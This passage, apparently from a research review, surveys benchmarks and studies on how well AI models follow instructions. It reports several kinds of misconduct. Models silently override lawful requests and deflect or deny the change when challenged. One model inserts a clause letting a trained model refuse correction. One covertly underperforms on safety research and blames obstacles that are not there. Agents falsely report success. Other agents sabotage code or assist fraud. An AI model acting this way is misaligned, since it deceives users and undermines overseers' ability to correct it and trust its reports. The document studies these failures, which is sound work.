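Sonnet 4 was better than Sonnet 3.5 at deciding whether to ask. When the prompt only mentioned that questions were allowed, Sonnet 4 made the right decision 74 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Sonnet 3.5. With the wording that worked best for each model, Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent and Sonnet 3.5 reached 84 percent. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, however strongly the prompt encouraged it, even though it solves fully described problems about as well as Sonnet 4. Skill at programming therefore does not guarantee that a model will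 notice or admit that it lacks information.

The quality of the questions also differed. Llama asked questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?", which drew out little information. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that a user might not know. The Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 learned about as much from an average of four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

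Real users are probably less patient than the simulated one, and they usually leave more clues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete problem reports contain more code, error messages and links than the reports they shortened themselves. Agents may therefore need to ask less in practice than they did in the experiment.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users also reveal what they want without being asked, by adding details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* imitates this by splitting complete instructions into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

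A simulator chooses which piece of the instruction to reveal next, at most one per turn. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the pieces run out, so the assistant can make several attempts. The researchers used 600 instructions covering programming, databases, software commands, arithmetic, describing tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models.

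The researchers split the average loss of 39 percent into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between that score and its score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. On average, the same model with the same instruction scored 50 points lower in a bad run than in a good one. The researchers conclude that models mostly remain able to do the task but become much less dependable.

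That conclusion partly reflects the choice of measures. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either right or wrong. With ten runs, two correct answers are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100, and two wrong ones are enough to put the 10th at 0. A model that went from eight correct answers to two would therefore show no change in aptitude or unreliability. The drop in average performance is a safer guide to how much users lose.

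The researchers attribute the loss to several behaviors. Models propose a complete solution before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and stick to their earlier answers when the user adds details. They also neglect what the user said in the middle of the conversation. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their answers were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

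When the simulated user repeated all the earlier details at every turn, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it reached with complete instructions. Even splitting an instruction into two pieces lowered scores, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Scores did not fall in translation, where each new piece could be added to the previous ones.

When details came in pieces, stronger models lost about the same percentage of their scores as weaker ones, but they still gave better answers overall. Averaged over the six tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78 to 47, and Llama 3.1 8B from 43 to 25. A user who explains things bit by bit would still be better off with Gemini in most cases. On software commands, however, Gemini fell from 98 with complete instructions to 36 with piecemeal ones, below Llama's 46.

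### Requests that change

People also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) added both to the test in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. If a user asks for a good restaurant in New York, then in the paper's terms adding "I am vegan" is a *reveal*, changing New York to Brooklyn is a *revision*, and going on to book a table is a *switch*.

They built each conversation backwards from a benchmark task. The last turn completes the original task, so the benchmark's checker can score the result. For the earlier turns, a language model invented details for the user to correct later and related tasks for the user to move on from. In the main experiment, each kind of change occurred twice, so conversations had up to seven turns.

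Tack and colleagues fixed the content of the user's messages in advance, so an assistant that asked a question got no real answer. The experiment therefore tests how well models keep track of what a user wants, not how well they ask questions. It also includes three successive OpenAI models. The table shows their accuracy with the complete instruction and with the changing request, followed by the relative loss in brackets.

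| Task | Sample | GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.2 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 | 98 → 82 (16.3%) | 99 → 83 (16.2%) | 99 → 80.5 (18.7%) |
| Database queries | 100 | 72 → 66 (8.3%) | 77 → 61 (20.8%) | 80 → 71 (11.3%) |
| Web research | 100 | 49 → 34 (30.6%) | 53 → 50 (5.7%) | 65 → 57 (12.3%) |
| Coding | 50 | 72 → 0 (100%) | 80 → 62 (22.5%) | 86 → 80 (7.0%) |

On mathematics, the loss hardly changed between models. On coding, it fell from 100 percent to 22.5 and then 7 percent. The other two tasks showed no steady trend. When requests changed, GPT 5.5 still did better than GPT 5.1 on every task except mathematics, where the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance.

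The coding figures make the improvement look larger than it probably was. GPT 5.1 scored zero because it used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn. Almost all of those calls searched or read files, and fewer than four in 100 ran or edited code. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. Tack and colleagues doubled the allowance for two other models that tended to run out, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, lost nothing. GPT 5.1 might have done much better with a larger allowance, so its score is poor evidence that it misunderstood the user.

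The samples are also small. Each of the 50 coding problems is worth two points, so GPT 5.5's loss amounts to three problems. The improvement from GPT 5.2 to GPT 5.5 is more believable than the one before it, because neither model scored zero, but it is still a difference of nine solved problems.

Switching to another task caused the most trouble on mathematics and database queries. On mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 96 percent when the user only revealed details, 97 percent when the user only revised them and 87.5 percent when the user switched tasks. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. The model was correct 98 percent of the time after two reveals but only 82 percent of the time after two switches.

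Tack and colleagues lengthened conversations from four turns to seven. GPT 5.1's accuracy stayed at about 87 percent when the extra turns repeated earlier messages but fell to 82 percent when they contained new changes, so the changes lowered accuracy rather than the length. More reasoning made little difference to GPT 5.1. In the GPT 5.4 family, the mini and full versions performed similarly, while the nano version lost much more accuracy.

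Restating the user's current wishes at each turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches from 65 to 75 percent. It scored 80 percent with the complete instruction. The model therefore had some trouble working out the current request and some trouble acting on it while outdated details remained in the conversation.

#### Is the loss constant?

These results count against the claim by Liu and colleagues that models of every size lose the same share of their performance. The claim fits mathematics, where all nine models that Tack and colleagues tested lost between 16 and 23 percent. But the loss ranged from 4 to 30 percent on database queries and from about 6 to 71 percent on web research. On coding, it ranged from none to 22.5 percent, even without the three zeros.

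The loss on mathematics may be steady because the models seem equally capable on these school problems. All nine solved at least 95 percent of the original problems, so the test barely distinguishes them when the instruction is complete. It would be surprising if they differed greatly on a harder version of the same problems.

Newer models may also have become better at handling details that arrive gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, GPT-4.1's score on arithmetic fell from 92 to 71 when the request came in pieces. Tack and colleagues used problems from the same collection, and GPT 5.5's score fell from 99 to 96 when they revealed details gradually and changed nothing else. But they revealed the details in fewer steps than the other paper did, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better models.

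### How far simulated users resemble people

All these experiments depend on a simulated or scripted user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The people role-played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks and talked to the same customer service agent as the simulators. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

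Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 and 29 percent for people. Simulators also tended to provide names and order numbers at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. On an index of similarity to people, the small GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and GPT-5 scored 72.4, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

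If a simulated user volunteers everything, researchers can't tell an assistant that asks good questions from one that doesn't. Researchers who study clarification therefore tell their simulators to hold information back, and some check that the simulators do so. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of 667 simulated answers for each of two trained assistants. The share of details that the assistant had not asked about was only 1 percent for one assistant and 3 percent for the other. A simulator can pass this check and still be unrealistic, because real people sometimes mention things unprompted.

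*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine points, which is more than many of the differences between the assistants in this section. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

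A lower score for the assistant does not prove that a simulator is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which assistants performed much worse with simulators trained on real users' messages, and interprets this as exposing hidden weaknesses. But Zhou and colleagues tested specialised simulators, including one trained on real users' messages, and found them less similar to people than most general models. They think agents failed with these simulators because the simulators followed their role poorly, not because they behaved like demanding customers.

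When comparing models, the worst fault in a simulator would be favouring one of them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, approving broken work or treating one agent more warmly than the others. They applied the checks that four earlier studies had used to assess simulators. No set of checks caught more than six faults, and none caught the favouritism, even though it changed the ranking of the agents.

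Their own checks caught all ten, but they had designed the checks with these faults in mind. When they applied the checks to six simulators, using 351 real sessions, no simulator was best in every respect, and the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that stayed closest to what individual users wanted. A simulator may therefore be good enough to show which of two models is better without reliably showing how often either one satisfies a particular person.

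Some newer tests start from what real people asked for instead of inventing a hidden intent. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents into tasks for new agents. A simulated user corrects the new agent when needed, and the test checks the finished code and counts the corrections. An agent that needs fewer corrections for the same result has presumably understood the programmer better.

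The simulated user in that test can only repeat what the programmer originally said, which may not fit a different agent's mistakes. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses this by extracting the programmer's aims from the session and writing new replies to suit what the new agent does. In one part of the study, 16 developers reviewed replays of their own sessions with three other agents, so they could see what the simulator had asked for on their behalf.

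## Tests in which the instruction is complete

If a prompt contains every requirement, the model does not need to guess or ask what is wanted. When the output still misses a requirement, either the model could not carry out the instruction, or it could have but did something else. As with the missing visa reminder, the output rarely shows which of these happened.

### Editing a document twenty times

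Suppose a non-profit organisation asks a model to split its accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, and later asks it to merge the files back into one list in date order. The final file should match the original, and any difference is damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a test on this idea, called DELEGATE-52. Each task has one instruction for an edit, σ, and another for its reverse, σ⁻¹. The model applies both to a document *s* and produces

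ŝ = σ⁻¹(σ(s))

A perfect model returns the original, so ŝ = s. The model makes each edit in a new session, so it has only the files it is given and can't look back at the original.

The test uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including code, subtitles, recipes, crystallography and music notation. The model also receives several related files that it doesn't need. For each domain, a program breaks the documents into parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. General measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

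Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits. The table shows the scores for OpenAI's main series, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
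| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored almost five times as high as GPT-4o. More than half of that improvement came with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 brought no further improvement, but GPT-5.1 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5. A test of only two edits would have given the wrong impression of both later steps, because at that point GPT-5 was slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 was slightly behind GPT-5. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 also scored about 48 after 20 edits, so extra reasoning alone did not protect the documents.

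Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 80.9, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1. The average for all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains, but 17 of the 19 models reached it in Python code. This may be because developers train models heavily on programming, although code is also easier to check for mistakes while editing.

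The errors were mostly infrequent but severe. A user who skims the result will probably not notice that a few entries are missing from a long list of expenses, and people who delegate this work may lack the time or knowledge to check every line.

A round trip measures damage to the file better than it measures whether the model followed the instructions. A model that ignored both instructions and returned the file untouched would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the edits. But the method can miss a mistake that the second edit undoes. If a user asks for the newest entries first and the model puts the oldest first, restoring the original order hides the error. The test is also harsher than most office work, because nobody looks at the document between edits and every edit restructures much of it.

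Laban and colleagues also tested four models with software tools, which let a model change a few lines instead of writing out the whole file again. The models scored an average of 6 points lower with tools than without them. GPT-5.4 lost about 3 points, falling from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still mostly rewrote files, though GPT-5.4 ran code much more often than GPT-4.1 did. The setup was basic, and a better one might reverse the result.

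Developers have released several stronger models since this test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a task in which the company asked its models to make every page of a web application load faster. Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40, while Opus 5 achieved smaller improvements and altered how the application behaved. This is a developer's account of one task, but it is consistent with the OpenAI series, since the newer model did more of what the user asked and made fewer unrequested changes.

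### Rules that are easy to check

IFBench, a test from Ai2, uses unusual rules, such as never starting two consecutive words with the same letter, making sentences the same length, or putting a keyword in an exact position. The prompts come from real conversations, and the model has to follow several rules in one answer. The rules are so precise that a tester doesn't have to guess what the user meant.

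The IFBench scores that Ai2 (2026) published in May show little connection with general capability. Artificial Analysis gave three models the same overall index of 57, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent on IFBench, GPT-5.4 scored 73.9, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no more than 58.6. IFBench is itself part of that index, so Opus 4.7 must have made up the difference on the index's other tests. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest IFBench score, 82.9 percent.

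Model size also mattered little. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0, slightly more than either, although it had finished 45 points behind Pro on DELEGATE-52. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku was within about four points of the much larger Opus 4.7. When the instruction is complete, a bigger model may therefore be far better at long, careful editing without being any better at following a rule about first letters.

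Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers concentrate on training models for programming and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves how well the models follow complex instructions. This would explain why scores cluster by developer. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by only 2 points.

IFBench shows whether a model can follow several arbitrary rules at once. People do give such instructions, for example when they ask for exactly three sentences and no jargon. But they care about some instructions more than others, and IFBench can't show whether the rules a model breaks are the ones that matter.

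### Doing the job but ignoring how

An AI agent can complete a task while breaking an instruction. Suppose Clara asks an agent to answer her husband's email about dinner, with a standing instruction to text him afterwards. If the agent sends a good email but doesn't text him, a test that checks only the email will count this as a success.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test that scores the outcome separately from whether the agent followed the instructions. The test simulates 35 services, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe, with 809 functions that an agent can call. In 97 of its 396 public tasks, the agent can find everything it needs but has to follow extra instructions about how to act or communicate, such as checking something before it acts or reporting back in a fixed format. Another 99 tasks add such instructions to a request that omits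 something only the user knows.

In these two groups, 30.6 percent of failed attempts met every requirement of the task except an instruction about how to do it. Agents most often broke instructions about the content and presentation of their answers, when to ask or assume, and what process to follow.

This share is hard to generalise because of how the team built the tasks. Annotators started with tasks that a strong model could do and added instructions intended to make it fail, often by requiring it to depart from its usual behaviour. Users don't choose their instructions to defeat the model, so they should encounter fewer such failures. But a user who checks only whether the email went out won't notice the ones that occur.

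An agent's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. The team tested each of 12 models with five harnesses. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with a harness called OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0 percent of attempts across all the tasks, and the best model with public weights reached 52.4 percent. On average, the four harnesses meant for ordinary users did almost exactly as well as a bare one.

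The average hides large effects on individual models, however. When a request left something out, OpenHands raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.3 points over the bare harness and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 10.7. Changing the harness thus raised Sonnet 5's score relative to Opus 4.6's by 21 points. When a new model seems to ignore instructions, the cause may be the software around it.

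### An instruction against a habit

Models learn to continue patterns as well as to follow instructions, and the two can conflict. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) tests this with fabricated conversations. The user gives an instruction, such as to answer in a certain language or always produce a particular word. The researchers then insert up to 50 answers, attributed to the model, that do something else. The model's next answer shows whether it follows the instruction or the pattern.

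Across 13 models and 16 instructions, average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1 to 99 percent. The first version of *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* describes these rates as largely uncorrelated with standard measures of capability. A later version reports that more capable models were better at sticking to instructions that set them a task, but not to instructions that called for a fixed output. The researchers attribute the difference to how varied the required outputs are. Perhaps a model is less likely to fall into a pattern when it has to work out something new each time.

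Every model eventually followed the pattern. Reasoning only delayed this, and telling the model that someone had inserted the earlier answers helped only partly.

The conversations are artificial, but something similar could happen in a real one. Suppose a user asks for answers in French and the model slips into English for a few turns. Those English answers then form a pattern that conflicts with the request. The experiment suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily return to French without a reminder, and that the model is easier to correct after one English answer than after ten.

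### When the model changes the request

The failures described so far are mostly failures of skill or attention. A model may also write something other than what was requested because the request conflicts with what it has learned to treat as good advice or good conduct. If it doesn't mention the change, this is a *silent override*.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clearly worded business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. A model passed if it wrote what the user requested or kept any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. The table shows how often models silently weakened or altered the instructions.

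| Model | Requests with a silent override |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the other 11 models | 4.5% |

The 13 models from outside the Claude series averaged 5.8 percent. Each model answered each request only once, but the gap between the two Claude models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the two Claude models is less certain. These percentages count missing results as no override, and excluding them narrows the difference between Opus and Fable from 13 points to 10.5.

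Overrides were concentrated in four areas. The two Claude models changed the request in 70.8 percent of legal tasks, 66.7 percent of demanding personnel tasks, 65.4 percent of healthcare operations tasks, and the same share of finance tasks. AlShikh's percentages imply 12 or 13 requests in each of these areas, which would mean the two models overrode about 67 percent of the requests there and 20 percent of those in the other eight areas. A learned habit of protecting people seems a more likely cause than poor execution, because drafts in these four areas can hurt an employee, a patient or a customer. Poor execution would not obviously produce this pattern, since a payment period is no harder to copy than a setting in a computer program.

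How much of this is disobedience depends on what counts as an override, and AlShikh does not explain in the abstract who or what decided. The other 13 models overrode 19.9 percent of the legal requests but only 5 or 6 percent in the other three areas, which suggests that the difference comes from the legal requests themselves. Contracts normally contain exceptions and safeguards, so a user who asks for a clause may expect a competent draft to include them. A strict judge would count a standard safeguard as an override, while a lenient one would accept that the model had correctly inferred an unstated requirement. Strict judging could raise the rates for every model, but it would not explain why two models differ so much from the rest.

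AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of their overrides over four turns of conversation. The model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement in 75.4 percent of these cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0 percent. A user who spots a change can therefore often get the model to admit it. The admissions are weaker evidence of why the model made the change, because a model under pressure may simply agree with the accusation.

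It can be hard to find out why a model departed from an instruction. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make another model accept correction by its developers, "even in extreme cases". Opus added a clause that let the model refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The training then failed. The model never consented to retraining at any dose, although the same technique had instilled other unlikely beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed it, Opus wrote that it had added the clause itself and that its notes recorded no reason for it. This is one person's experience, but it shows how an unreported change can mislead a user, since Lundqvist could easily have concluded that the technique didn't work.

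AlShikh's result and Anthropic's account of the same model can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model on its automated audit of behaviour and is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the model rarely refused harmless requests. An agent that silently overrides its instruction by softening a contract clause has not refused anything and has stayed within the files it was allowed to change, so a test that counts refusals would record this as compliance.

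The override may also be unintended. In *Claude's Constitution*, its description of how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals. The override also does not seem to extend to every kind of instruction, since Opus 5.5 always followed the written specification in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

Changes of this kind also occur in tasks other than drafting and in models other than Claude. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, of the research group Truthful AI, found what they call *covert value leakage* in models from several developers, where the models' values influenced their answers, mostly without the user being told. In a task that required rough numerical estimates, the reasoning of Claude models often described an answer as unbiased when it was not. A user who asks for an estimate is asking for a number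 that doesn't depend on the model's values, so a biased estimate departs from the request, and nothing in the output reveals the bias.

### Working less well on some tasks

A model can also nominally follow an instruction while doing the work badly. OpenAI reported a case of this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* in November 2026. When its staff used GPT-6 Astra for AI safety research, they saw it give up on solutions that worked and blame obstacles that did not exist.

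To separate unwillingness from inability, OpenAI compared programming tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make models more capable, and about 10 percent when it was to make them safer. The drop was linked to Astra's ethical doubts about the work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

This is one of the clearest cases of a newer model departing from its instructions in a way that its predecessor did not. The gap was between two kinds of work, so Astra could have held back on safety research and still been more useful for it than Sol. A researcher who compared only the totals would have missed the problem, and OpenAI's monitoring programs mostly missed it too.

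*Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site らぼまる, describes a smaller study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Researchers asked the agent to write fast programs for specialised chips and varied how they framed the task. At first, the share of programs that were correct and faster than a standard library fell from 92 to 69 percent, a relative drop of 25 percent. On 36 new problems the drop shrank to 7 percent, with a margin of error from a 25 percent fall to an 11 percent rise.

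That result is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the first estimate. The agent also did more work under the unusual framing, and it would more likely have done less if it had been holding back on purpose. Matched tasks are a good way to look for hidden underperformance only if there are enough of them.

### Cheating, and a release that OpenAI cancelled

Some agents report success on a task they have not done properly. The security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of this in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

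Two of these models also appear in AlShikh's study, where their order is reversed. Fable cheated about half as often as Neon but silently overrode requests about twice as often. The two behaviours may have different causes, since an agent that cheats gets credit for work it hasn't done, whereas a model that softens a personnel policy has no obvious reward for doing so. Training against one behaviour could therefore leave the other unchanged, so a low cheating rate is not enough to show that a model follows instructions.

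The ranking on Gray Swan's tracker also differs from IFBench's, where xAI's models came first. IFBench tested earlier versions of Grok, but the difference is still a warning that a model may be good at one part of following instructions, such as keeping a keyword in the right place, and bad at another, such as being honest about whether a task is finished.

OpenAI's recent models did not improve steadily either. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards, with more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate, followed in November. Comparing only released models leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra and makes OpenAI's progress look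 smoother than it was.

### Refusing, flagging and changing silently

Some departures from a complete instruction are more unfaithful than others. Suppose a company has negotiated 90 days to pay its supplier and asks a model to draft the clause. The model has learned that small suppliers suffer from late payment. The table shows five things the model might do.

| Response | The draft matches the request | The user knows about any departure |
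|---|---|---|
| Drafts 90 days | Yes | There is none |
| Drafts 90 days and recommends 30 in a separate note | Yes | There is none |
| Drafts 30 days and points out the change | No | Yes |
| Declines to draft the clause and says why | There is no draft | Yes |
| Drafts 30 days and says nothing | No | No |

The second response is fully faithful. It meets AlShikh's standard because the user has the clause they wanted and some advice they can ignore. It also shows that a model can voice its reservations and still do the work.

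The third and fourth responses don't deliver what the user wanted, so on a strict definition their fidelity is low. But they leave the decision with the user, who can change the number back, give a reason for the 90 days or write the clause without help. An open refusal may be annoying, and in a harmless case like this one it is probably wrong, but it doesn't mislead the user about whether they got what they asked for.

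The last response breaks two requirements. It gets the payment period wrong, and it doesn't tell the user. Almost anyone who delegates work would expect to be told without having to ask. The company may send the contract, and the supplier may sign it. As with the trip that an assistant quietly moved to October, the user believes the model followed their decision when it followed its own judgement.

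This is also why an open refusal would have been better than what GPT-6 Astra did. Some of the safety research involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that openly declining that work would arguably have been right. A researcher can give a refused task to someone else, but may take deliberately poor work as evidence that the idea was bad, as Lundqvist might have done.

Some unannounced changes meet a requirement the user left unstated, and these are not overrides. For example, a user whose requested clause contains a spelling mistake wants it corrected without a note. The payment period case is different because the user would object on finding out, and a tester can check this by asking users directly. It is harder to classify a change such as adding a routine safeguard to a contract, which would please some users and make others angry. In such cases a short note takes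 little effort, and the model doesn't have to know which kind of user it is working for.

However, telling models to mention every problem can lead them to ask unnecessary questions. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested prompts that contained contradictory instructions, which models often failed to acknowledge. When the researchers told the models to point out such conflicts and ask for clarification, they did so, but they also began to ask when there was no conflict. Ozer and Nti found that models can also notice a conflict without reporting it.

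There are also requests that a model should not carry out faithfully. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code and agents that assisted fraud. An agent that assists fraud may be doing what the person in charge of it wants, so high fidelity would not prevent the harm, and training a model never to depart from its instructions would make this problem worse. Training it to depart openly would avoid this, because a refusal stops the fraud as well as sabotage does and lets honest users trust the work they receive.

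Scoring needs to record whether the model did what the user asked, openly departed from it, or departed without saying so. A test that records only task completion gives an open refusal and a silent override the same mark of zero, or gives the override full marks if the checker misses the change. A test that penalizes only refusals favors models that override instructions silently. To find silent departures, testers have to compare the draft with the request line by line, because the model's own account of its work will not mention them.

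## Evidence from people using the models

When people get a better model, they usually see what it can do and change how they write prompts, so part of the gain from an upgrade may come from the users and not from the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured the two parts separately in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*.

In December 2023, researchers showed 1,893 people a target picture, such as a photograph of a building, and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each person one of three systems without saying which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model, GPT-4, rewriting every prompt first. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus of twice their basic pay.

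In most studies of real users, researchers have to guess what each person wanted. In this study, the target picture defines the intent exactly, and both the participant and the researchers can see it. A program generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. A second measure of similarity, designed to agree better with human judgement, gave consistent results.

People with DALL-E 3 did better from their first prompt to their tenth. They also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer and more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the longer prompts probably contained more description.

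### Splitting the gain between the model and the person

Jahani and colleagues reran the prompts from both groups on both models to find out how much the longer prompts mattered. The table illustrates this method with round numbers instead of the real scores.

| Who wrote the prompts | Score on the old model | Score on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| People using the old model | 60 | 65 |
| People using the new model | 61 | 70 |

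People using the old model score 60, and people using the new one score 70. The old prompts score 65 when run on the new model, so 5 of the 10 points gained come from changing the model alone. The other 5 come from the different prompts people write once they have tried the new model.

In the experiment, the total gain was 0.0164 on a scale where identical images score 1, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The model accounted for 51 percent of the gain and the changed prompts for 49 percent. The p-value of 0.024 for the prompts' contribution implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, so the prompts may have contributed very little of the gain or nearly all of it.

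The even split also depends on which change comes first. On DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored only 0.0020 higher than prompts written for DALL-E 2. This difference, which corresponds to the 61 in the table, could easily be due to chance. If we change the prompts first and then the model, the prompts account for about 12 percent of the gain and the model for 88 percent. More than a third of the gain appears only when the better model and the better prompts are combined, and there is no obvious way to divide that part between them.

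No participant switched models during the experiment, so the DALL-E 3 prompts came from people who had used only DALL-E 3 in the study. Someone with long-standing habits from an older model might adapt more slowly.

An experiment that keeps the prompt fixed measures only the step from 60 to 65, so it may understate what people eventually get from an upgrade. But participants achieved the step from 65 to 70 by stating more of what they wanted, and DALL-E 3 could use the extra details where DALL-E 2 could not, so that step is not an improvement in inferring intent.

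Weaker participants gained more from the upgrade than stronger ones. The study found no clear difference in how much the two groups benefited from changing their prompts, so adapting to a new model does not seem to require special skill.

### What automatic rewriting removed

When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, 58 percent of the gain disappeared (uncertainty range 40 to 76 percent). On the table's scale, these participants would have scored about 64 instead of 70, slightly below the score for old prompts run on the new model without rewriting. GPT-4 often added details nobody had asked for or subtly changed the prompts' meaning.

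The rewriting was meant to improve image quality, and someone who types "a dog on a beach" may well be glad of it, but these participants wanted one particular picture. They also didn't know that GPT-4 was changing their prompts, which makes this a silent override by the software around the model. The true damage may be larger than 58 percent, because the team could not completely stop GPT-4 from rewriting prompts in the group whose prompts were supposed to stay unchanged.

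DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are old image models, and there seems to be no equivalent experiment with text or code, where the split could be very different. A coding agent can read a project's files and ask questions, so it depends less on the wording of the first prompt than an image generator with no memory of earlier attempts does.

### Recognising the request without pleasing the user

An early user study from Munich tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers divided requests into detailed categories of intent and checked how well each model recognised these categories. They also used the categories to reformulate users' prompts, and asked how satisfied the users were with the answers.

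GPT-4 Turbo recognised common intents better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but often did worse on rare ones. This is roughly what Liu and colleagues' theory predicts for a stronger model that fits the average user more closely. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a rare type of request is different from an unusual wish within a common type, such as wanting to see factories when planning a trip.

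When the models recognised the intent correctly, users were more satisfied with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the reformulated prompts than with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. But they tended to be even more satisfied with the answers to their original prompts. Evidently, a model can identify what kind of help someone wants and still lose something when the request is restated, perhaps a detail or emphasis that the intent category does not include.

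Both models are now obsolete, so the exact comparison is of historical interest. The study also found that users quickly learned to write more effective prompts after seeing templates for reformulating them. As in the image experiment, people did better when they revised their prompts themselves than when software did it for them.

### Work graded by the people who need it

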